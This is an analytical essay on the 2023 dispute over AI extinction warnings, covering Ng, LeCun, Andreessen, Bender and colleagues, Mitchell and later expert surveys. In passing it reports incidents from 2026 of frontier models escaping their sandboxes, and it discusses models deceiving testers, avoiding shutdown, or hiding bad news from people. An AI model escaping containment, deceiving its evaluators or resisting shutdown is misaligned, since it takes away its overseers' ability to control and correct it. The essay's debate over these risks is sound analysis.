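# The techno-optimist and skeptic backlash against AI extinction warnings, mid-2023

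## The warnings of spring 2023 and the first objections

Between March and May 2023, some of the best-known researchers and executives in artificial intelligence warned publicly that the technology they were building might cause human extinction. Objections came within weeks from people who otherwise agreed on little. Several leading researchers and a prominent investor thought the danger was imaginary or very remote. Critics of the AI industry thought that talk of extinction helped the industry by drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

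An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The chatbots that prompted the warnings were large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict what comes next. The warnings were mostly about systems that might follow, first human-level AI, often called AGI, which would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and later AI that would exceed people. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

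### Four warnings in ten weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. The first warning, dated 22 March, was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. The signers said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The institute has since counted 31,810 signatures. Communications of the ACM reported that the early signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Elon Musk. The chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not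 sign.

Geoffrey Hinton then left Google. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. According to Fortune (2023), he told the New York Times that he resigned so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5* quoted him as saying it was "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

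On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for regulation of his own industry. He said: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (quoted in Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Altman supported licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release the most capable models. Such a rule would heavily burden open-weight models (then usually called "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because no license holder can control what others do with a downloaded copy.

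The last of the four warnings, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May and is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, among them Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun did not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about the risks and remedies. Because it was so short, the statement raised the risk of extinction without describing how it would come about, and skeptics attacked this omission.

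### What LeCun and Ng wanted instead of a pause

Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research group and now runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, had objected to the pause letter as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2023) reported that he called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought government enforcement would be anti-competitive. On 7 April he and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against the pause at length in an online event titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

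LeCun supported regulating AI products that might endanger the public, as governments already do with drugs, cars and airplanes. He thought regulating research was pointless because it would only reduce the knowledge engineers need to make AI safer. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* he calls the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism". He said that early cars had bad brakes and no safety belts, and that people added the protections progressively. He considered safety rules for human-level AI premature, as seatbelts would be before anyone had built a car. When a listener asked what would justify a pause, he said a company should withdraw a product if a small trial showed real harm, but that even this would not justify banning research. He also had technical reasons for thinking human-level AI distant and controllable, and he returned to them at the Munk Debate in June.

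Ng argued that a pause would itself do harm, because better models would help teachers and doctors. He thought labs and countries were competing too hard to stop voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to stop would be worse. Assuming human-level AI was fifty years away, he also could not see how a six-month delay would help with the forty-nine and a half years after it. This last argument depends on the fifty-year estimate. Six months is one percent of fifty years but ten percent of five, and some of the people who were worried expected major disruption within a few years.

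Ng instead preferred more safety research, more transparency, auditing, and public money for basic research. Much of this was already in the pause letter, whose signers had asked for an auditing and certification system and for public funding of technical safety work. The two camps disagreed over whether to stop training the next model in the meantime. LeCun's distinction between research and products is less clear here than it seems, because he described GPT-4 as product development. A product rule takes effect when a company releases something, which is too late if a model can do serious damage during training or inside the lab. LeCun's approach may well be enough if serious damage is possible only after release.

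Ng saw no realistic risk of "AI escape", because an AI would have to outsmart billions of people and because governments can order companies to shut down their servers. Supporters of the letter had compared AI with recombinant DNA, for which scientists agreed on containment measures at a 1975 conference at Asilomar. Ng thought those measures were wise because a pathogen can escape and governments cannot recall it.

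Ng's contrast between AI and pathogens no longer holds in the form he gave it, because some AI models have since escaped their developers' control. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, an account of a Las Vegas conference, Buntz (2026) noted that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had published incident reports on frontier models that occasionally did so. Hinton, who shared the stage there with Ng, called it "scary" that AIs had broken out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs run them. These incidents fall short of the scenario Ng called implausible, in which an AI defeats everyone who tries to stop it.

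### Ng asks for a scenario

In 2015 Ng had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was more careful after the extinction statement. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter of 7 June 2023, he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he asked readers to name people who could explain the danger to him.

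He spoke to Hinton, among others, and the two published part of their conversation a few days later. They agreed mainly that AI researchers needed a rough consensus about AI's risks, like the one climate scientists have about what is happening to the planet. Hinton's reason, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, was that as long as researchers disagree, outsiders can cherry-pick whichever opinion suits them. Both men also wanted the field to settle whether LLMs understand what they produce. Hinton believed they do, because predicting the next word well requires a model to build up features and let them interact, and he counted that as understanding. LeCun had said in April that the systems' grasp of reality was very superficial.

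No agreement on extinction followed. In October Ng reported in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that the people he had consulted worried about, for instance, a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI inadvertently wiping people out, as humans have wiped out other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and accused some of those spreading the fear of having money at stake. His complaint of vagueness is reasonable for the second scenario, which is an analogy without a mechanism. The bioweapon scenario is more specific, with an actor, a weapon and a motive, though it leaves open how much AI would help and how many people would die.

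### The objection from present harms

Ng's June letter also shows how mixed the opposition was. He cited both Marc Andreessen, an investor who had just published an essay on the benefits of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who calls extinction talk a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation. Ng had made the same argument in April, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, where he wrote that fear of speculative risks "distracts us from the real and present risks". He saw this as one more reason to let the technology advance, a conclusion Bender and her colleagues did not share.

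Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate) had a particular grievance, because the pause letter's first footnote cites their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The four published a reply on 31 March 2023. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, while objecting that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. According to the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, AI is already doing harm, and people and corporations are responsible for it. The four wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labor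 practices. This was more regulation than LeCun or Ng would have welcomed, and it was aimed at what companies were doing that year.

Some critics were also angry. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Fortune (2023) reported that she was also upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he held power at Google, particularly after the company ousted Gebru in 2020. When the extinction statement appeared, Bender compared its signers to a Scooby-Doo villain, using the monster as a mask for data theft, energy use and the spread of bias. Goudarzi (2023) reprinted the post the same day.

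*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published a day later, presented the signers with a dilemma. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. Otherwise, the threat was less pressing than war, pandemics or climate change. This argument works against an executive who signs and carries on as before, but it is weaker against a researcher who expects the danger in ten or twenty years and thinks preparing for it will take about that long.

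In June the journal Nature also objected to the warnings in an editorial. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves out other communities. Both arguments concern power, and they could be true even if the public worried no less about bias or misinformation.

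Defenders of the warnings replied that nobody has to choose between the two concerns. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposed a single regulatory framework for all the harms of AI, with human rights at its core. Whether the concerns compete is an empirical question, but for two years people on both sides mostly just asserted their answer.

### Does extinction talk crowd out other worries?

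For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

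As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

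One result in the second study did suggest distraction. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Their conclusion is fair, and it answers the simplest version of the objection, that frightened readers stop caring about biased software.

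The critics' main claim was about institutions, and the experiments provide little evidence about those. A survey participant can rate every danger at nine out of ten, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. The extinction headlines in the experiments also didn't replace other stories, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about faulty welfare algorithms. Five headlines in one sitting are also a weak substitute for months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, likewise interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds that leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

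Causation is just as hard to establish at that level. Investment in AI and the prominence of tech executives both grew during the months of the warnings, and critics connected the two. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry. Some lawmakers had heard the objection. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wrote that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it granted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. The committee listed the nearer dangers as cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It did not list discrimination or the treatment of workers, which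 "Stochastic Parrots" had put first.

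## Andreessen's essay of June 2023 and the replies to it

Marc Andreessen helped write the first popular web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the firm published his essay of about 7,000 words answering the warnings. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) dismissed the danger of extinction and almost every other fear about AI, and urged the West to build the technology as fast as it could.

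Andreessen is a techno-optimist, someone who holds that faster technical progress is the best answer to most problems, including those that technology causes. He published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In the June essay, he said he was bringing "the good news" and called developing AI a moral obligation to our children and our future. He also wanted to defend AI engineers against what he called "fear-mongering and doomerism", "doomers" being his dismissive word for people who warn of catastrophe. He added that his firm was "thrilled to back as many of them as we can", so he had a financial stake in the outcome, which his critics emphasized.

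### Intelligence and panic

Andreessen opens the essay by saying that smarter people do better at school, at work, in health and in much else, and that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He argues that AI would add to human intelligence by giving every child an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist an assistant, and every general an adviser that helps avoid needless deaths.

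Andreessen's argument is weak where it moves from individuals to societies. The evidence that clever people live better comes from comparing people with one another, and some of a clever person's gains, as in a lawsuit or a war, are someone else's losses. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in his annotations to the essay, complained that Andreessen had listed the successes of intelligence and left out the weapons. To Andreessen's point about generals, Jacobs replied that nations at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that advanced AI would help them do it.

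Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to a moral panic, a social contagion that inflates a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria. He says every important technology since electric lighting has caused one, and he cites Pessimists Archive, a project that documents old alarms. Jacobs asked where the archive records people who predicted harm correctly. It's a good question, because a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

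### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen then asks who gains from the panic. Economists speak of "Baptists and bootleggers" when sincere believers and people who stand to profit support the same reform. The label comes from Prohibition in the United States, when devout Christians wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was destroying society, and bootleggers made fortunes after legal sellers closed. Andreessen's Baptists are people who truly believe that AI poses an existential risk, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competitors.

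Andreessen fears regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Licensing could have this effect because getting a license takes lawyers, audits and compliance staff. A company with billions in revenue can afford these, but a startup may not be able to, and a volunteer who gives a model away has no revenue at all. The large company also employs the experts whom lawmakers consult when they write the rules. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right", because the bootleggers are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

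Andreessen's example of regulatory capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. By his account, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. This is thin evidence of capture, because Andreessen doesn't discuss how large the banks would have become without the law or whether it made their failure less dangerous.

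The argument also applies to Andreessen. Licensing that protected OpenAI and Google would hurt the startups his firm invests in. Paris Marx, a critic of the tech industry, wrote in Disconnect that talk of AI saving the world would inflate the value of AI companies whether or not they delivered, and recalled that a16z had been one of cryptocurrency's biggest boosters. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds. Neither observation proves Andreessen wrong. But he had written that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" was probably a bootlegger, and by that standard a stake in AI companies is also a reason to discount what someone says.

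The accusation returned in 2026, when AI companies issued more dire warnings and suggested that the industry coordinate to slow down. In a blog post, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replied that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics without company ties. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that all of them had published at leading AI venues.

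For the previous survey in the series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and the worried ones may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. The medians for respondents in industry and in universities were both at least 5%, which is hard to explain if company money produces the worry.

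Some of the evidence fits Alexander's argument less well. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found academics more skeptical of explosive AI progress than staff at the frontier labs, although 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Opinion may since have moved toward caution. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers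 favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though different samples and questions may explain part of the change.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in tech. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate.

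This is strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to advertise their products. It is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because Andreessen's argument does not require anyone to lie. A founder can sincerely fear AI and still favor a rule that smaller rivals cannot afford. Whether a rule has this effect depends on whom it covers and how much it costs to obey.

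### The "category error"

Andreessen accepts that impugning people's motives is not enough and turns to five risks. He calls the first, that AI will decide to kill humanity, "a profound category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution have primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. He says AI "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. LeCun made the related claim that AI will lack a drive to dominate.

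The usual reply is that a system can pursue an objective without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent, but it will take the opponent's queen if that helps it win, and the opponent does well to treat it as trying to win. The people who warn of extinction mostly do not imagine a machine that hates us. In an old blog post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman thought it more probable that an AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out while pursuing another goal. He wrote that most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the underlying problem as getting exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Grace and colleagues described Russell's argument to some of their survey respondents, and 54% of them rated the problem very important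 or among the most important in the field.

Andreessen's point about evolution is a reason to doubt that AI will seek survival or power for its own sake, and the researchers in the same survey were unsure about power too. They were asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" got the lowest median odds, and was the only trait with a median below 50%. But an AI might seek resources, or avoid being switched off, because this helps with whatever task it has. How often that will happen depends on how people train AI systems and what they ask them to do, and we can infer little about either from the fact that AI is not alive.

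The 2026 incident reports on escaped models also undermine his premise that people control AI, and those models did not have to be alive to escape. Jacobs noticed an inconsistency within the essay as well. Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he discusses its benefits, but as a program that wants nothing when he discusses its dangers.

### Can anyone test the warnings?

Andreessen's other objection to the extinction warnings is that they are unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know we were entering a danger zone. He then compares people who worry about extinction to a millenarian cult and says they want bans on AI, airstrikes on data centers and even nuclear war. Jacobs replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who proposed the airstrikes, is hardly a typical critic of AI.

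The questions are fair, although the comparison is not. Supporters of the warnings cannot run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test many of the steps that could lead to it, such as whether a model can break out of a closed environment, deceive its testers, or help an amateur make a weapon. They can also check forecasts of how fast AI will improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These results count against the view that talk of rapid progress was hype, but they provide little evidence about whether capable systems will turn on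 people.

Some people who worry about extinction agree that the decisive evidence may come late, but they draw the opposite conclusion from Andreessen's. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimated the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If we cannot test for the danger before it arrives, Andreessen's assurance that AI won't kill us is as untestable as the warnings. The remaining disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof, which Andreessen puts entirely on those who want to slow down.

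### Social harm and the word "alignment"

The second risk is that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen argues mainly that trying to prevent this harm would be worse than the harm itself, not that it won't happen. He had watched social media companies come under pressure to remove more and more content, and he expects the same "thought police" to decide what AI may produce. He thinks this matters more for AI because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". That prediction fits poorly with his opening claim that AI is a program like any other.

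Andreessen's worry about censorship is reasonable, but it applies to only part of the second risk. He treats algorithmic bias as the mathematical counterpart of hate speech. But a hiring program that rejects qualified women is a decision-making tool, and correcting it doesn't censor anyone. Researchers also took the speech problem seriously. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the eleven scenarios.

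Andreessen also gets the history of the word "alignment" largely backwards. He says that people who feared extinction used to speak of "AI safety", and that the newer term "AI alignment" belongs to people who worry about harm to society. But Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50/50, as Alexander notes. Researchers like him worked on alignment to prevent a catastrophe. Companies have also used the word for making chatbots inoffensive, which may have misled Andreessen. His question of whose values an AI should follow is legitimate under either meaning.

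### Jobs and inequality

Andreessen's most careful argument is about jobs. He argues that people who fear mass unemployment commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. In his account, when machines make production cheaper, prices fall, customers spend the savings on other things, and the companies that make those things hire. Wages rise too, because workers with better tools produce more, and employers who won't pay for that will lose them to employers who will. He concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

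The mechanism is real and explains why two centuries of machinery did not leave most people idle. It works as long as people remain worth paying for something. Suppose a worker produces $200 of value a day. If an AI that does the same work costs $300 a day, the worker is still worth hiring at up to $200. If the AI costs $20, no employer will pay the worker more than $20. The worker can move to a new industry, as Andreessen expects, but if AI does the new work just as cheaply, the same limit on wages applies. This example doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. Wages might hold up if demand for AI exceeded the supply of computers and raised its price again, or if customers preferred human nurses and teachers, but these possibilities don't justify saying "never".

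Andreessen says that if machines replaced all human labor, prices would drop to almost nothing and consumers' spending power would soar. But people who live on wages would then have no income to buy even cheap goods, unless they owned shares or the government supported them.

So far the labor market has fit Andreessen's account better than his opponents'. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a small increase in jobs. This is a weak test of Andreessen's "never", because the executives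 who used AI did so for only an hour and a half a week on average. The reported effects on productivity also fall short of the boom he promised.

On inequality, the fourth risk, he argues that owners of a technology grow richest by selling it to everyone, so customers end up with most of the value. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper ones. He adds that Elon Musk became the richest man in the world this way. That lends some support to the other side, since a product can reach everyone while the profits go to a few. Cheap access to chatbots would also not compensate someone whose wage had fallen to $20 a day.

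### Misuse

Andreessen accepts the fifth risk, that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will use AI to do more harm. He rejects a ban, arguing that AI is easier to obtain than plutonium and that only a totalitarian world government could suppress it. Instead, he proposes that the state enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and making bioweapons, and that defenders use AI too. He also suggests countering fake videos with cryptographic signatures that let people prove their content is genuine.

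Some experts share the concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% picked it.

On cyberattacks, the evidence partly supports Andreessen's remedy. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so defense can work. However, existing law did not prevent the rise, and some of the attackers used cheap open models, which Andreessen wants to leave unregulated.

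Andreessen's remedy is weakest for biological weapons. A bank can recover from a theft and improve its security before the next one, but a prosecution for an engineered epidemic would come after people had died, and a defender with an equally good AI would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The case for controlling some models before release depends on dangers like this, and his observation that the crime is already illegal doesn't address it.

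### China and the five-point plan

After the five risks, Andreessen turns to the one he calls the greatest, that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to export it to the rest of the world. He proposes Ronald Reagan's strategy toward the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose."

Andreessen's plan has five points. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, without any government protection from competitors. Startups should have the same freedom, with neither obstacles nor help from the government. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together to use AI to defend against its misuse and against disease, malnutrition and climate change. Finally, the West should use its companies, scientists and governments to achieve dominance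 in AI, "including ultimately inside China itself".

Jacobs thought Andreessen wanted a government that pays companies like his and does not regulate them. The plan does favor the businesses a16z invests in, but its support for open models conflicts with its goal of keeping the West ahead of China, because Chinese developers can download an open-weight model as easily as Americans can. If AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by", as Andreessen says when arguing against a ban, no country can expect to keep it from a rival, and any Western lead would have to come from better chips, better engineers or faster adoption.

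Andreessen's plan depends most on his first argument, because a race with China is worth winning if the winner controls what it builds. Someone who thinks advanced AI may escape human control will take little comfort in an American company building it first.

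## LeCun, Mitchell and the Munk Debate of 22 June 2023

LeCun argued publicly in June 2023 that the extinction warnings were wrong. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun told a press event in Paris on 13 June that the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and said the machines would still run in a data center with an off switch.

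Nine days later, LeCun made his case at the Munk Debate in Toronto, in a hall that Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes as sold out. He and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four before the debate, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcripts.

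### LeCun's case: an engineering problem

LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. Nobody could have explained how to do that in 1930, because nobody had built one, but engineers later made turbojets so reliable that people fly without worrying. Nobody has built human-level AI either, so he was not surprised that people struggle to imagine how to control it.

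The comparison works if AI fails the way engines do. A failed engine can kill everyone on an airplane, but investigators on the ground find the fault and the next engine is better. People who warn of extinction fear a failure that would leave nobody able to correct it.

LeCun answered that progress will be gradual. He said people will have to build human-level AI deliberately, so it won't simply emerge. They will begin with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them in a sandbox, and turn them off if something goes wrong. If they can't make the technology safe, they won't build it. He cited as a precedent the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous.

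The AI models that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 are a problem for this argument, since the sandbox was supposed to be the safe place for testing. But the labs noticed the escapes and reported them, which is how gradual engineering should work. The nuclear precedent is less convincing. Giving up nuclear cars was easy because gasoline cars worked well, but the great powers kept their nuclear weapons because the weapons gave them an advantage over rivals. Companies and governments may be tempted to keep advanced AI for the same reason.

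LeCun also denied that an intelligent machine would want power. He argued that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans, he said, have no such desire, and the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. He concluded that engineers can build machines that are intelligent and subservient. This is a better argument than Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster, because it allows for machines that have goals. But it addresses only one motive for doing harm. People have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest for timber and farmland, without any wish to dominate orangutans.

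LeCun expected well-meaning people to have more powerful AI than criminals and terrorists, because the well-meaning are more numerous and better funded. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. His argument works where defenders can respond as fast as attackers, but, like Andreessen's similar argument, it is less reassuring about an engineered epidemic.

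LeCun called autoregressive LLMs, which produce their output one piece at a time, "intrinsically unsafe", and said this would still be true if making them larger led to human-level intelligence. He did not believe it would, because he thought they lacked essential components. Much of his reassurance therefore depends on this technical forecast. If LLMs do reach human level, his own view of them puts him close to the people he was debating.

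### The design he proposed instead

LeCun had outlined a replacement in a 2022 position paper. A blog post, *On A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence by Yann LeCun* (2025), quotes the abstract, in which he combines a "configurable predictive world model" with behavior driven by intrinsic motivation. The world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores them, giving higher scores to results the system should avoid. The system then carries out the plan with the lowest expected score. LeCun expected such a system to be controllable because its designers could build its objectives and limits into the cost module, whereas an LLM has no comparable part.

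He told Griffiths that nobody had built this yet and that "we don't know if it works". A moment later he said that he had a solution and so was not worried, but an unbuilt solution that may not work does not justify that confidence.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the design leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The cost module has roughly the role that innate drives, such as the aversion to pain, have in people. The designers have to specify costs that make the system care about human beings, and Byrnes argued that nobody knows how. If they impose a cost whenever the system sees a person in distress, a good planner might find that the lowest-cost plan is to hide bad news from people, sedate them, or look away.

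Byrnes expected LeCun's approach to produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity. If so, the well-meaning majority would have no trustworthy AI to defend itself with, and LeCun's answer on misuse would fail too. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests design changes that might address his objection. Even if they do, the reply is a proposal for further research, whereas LeCun presented the system as his reason not to worry.

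### The bet due in June 2028

LeCun bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years as developers replaced them with more controllable systems that might be able to reason and plan. The five years end in June 2028, and so far the evidence is against him. In June 2026 Mitchell, who shares many of his doubts about LLMs, still described them in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, as the systems underlying today's chatbots.

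LLMs have also become much better at the things LeCun said they could not do. In a July 2026 Quanta Magazine interview with Mitchell, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz discussed an AI model that had solved the unit distance problem, an old question from Paul Erdős. The model had combined two parts of mathematics in a way people had not really tried before. It's hard to call this anything but reasoning, even if it works differently from a mathematician's.

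LeCun may still be right about a narrower claim. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system "trained on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. The success of current systems does not refute this, because developers now add a great deal of other training, including human feedback on the model's answers. But he bet that LLMs would disappear, which is a stronger claim. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that works on world models, and he has about eighteen months left to win the bet. Losing would also weaken his case on safety, because the industry would be approaching human-level AI with the kind of system he considered unsafe.

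### Mitchell's case: no agency and no evidence

Mitchell had different reasons for rejecting the resolution. She told Griffiths that AI systems have no agency or desires, and that people imagine otherwise because the systems talk. She also doubted that LLMs could understand the world as people do. Children learn by acting on things and seeing what happens, and much of what they learn never appears in text.

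She therefore thought human-level AI was a long way off, a view with some historical support. The following month, in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

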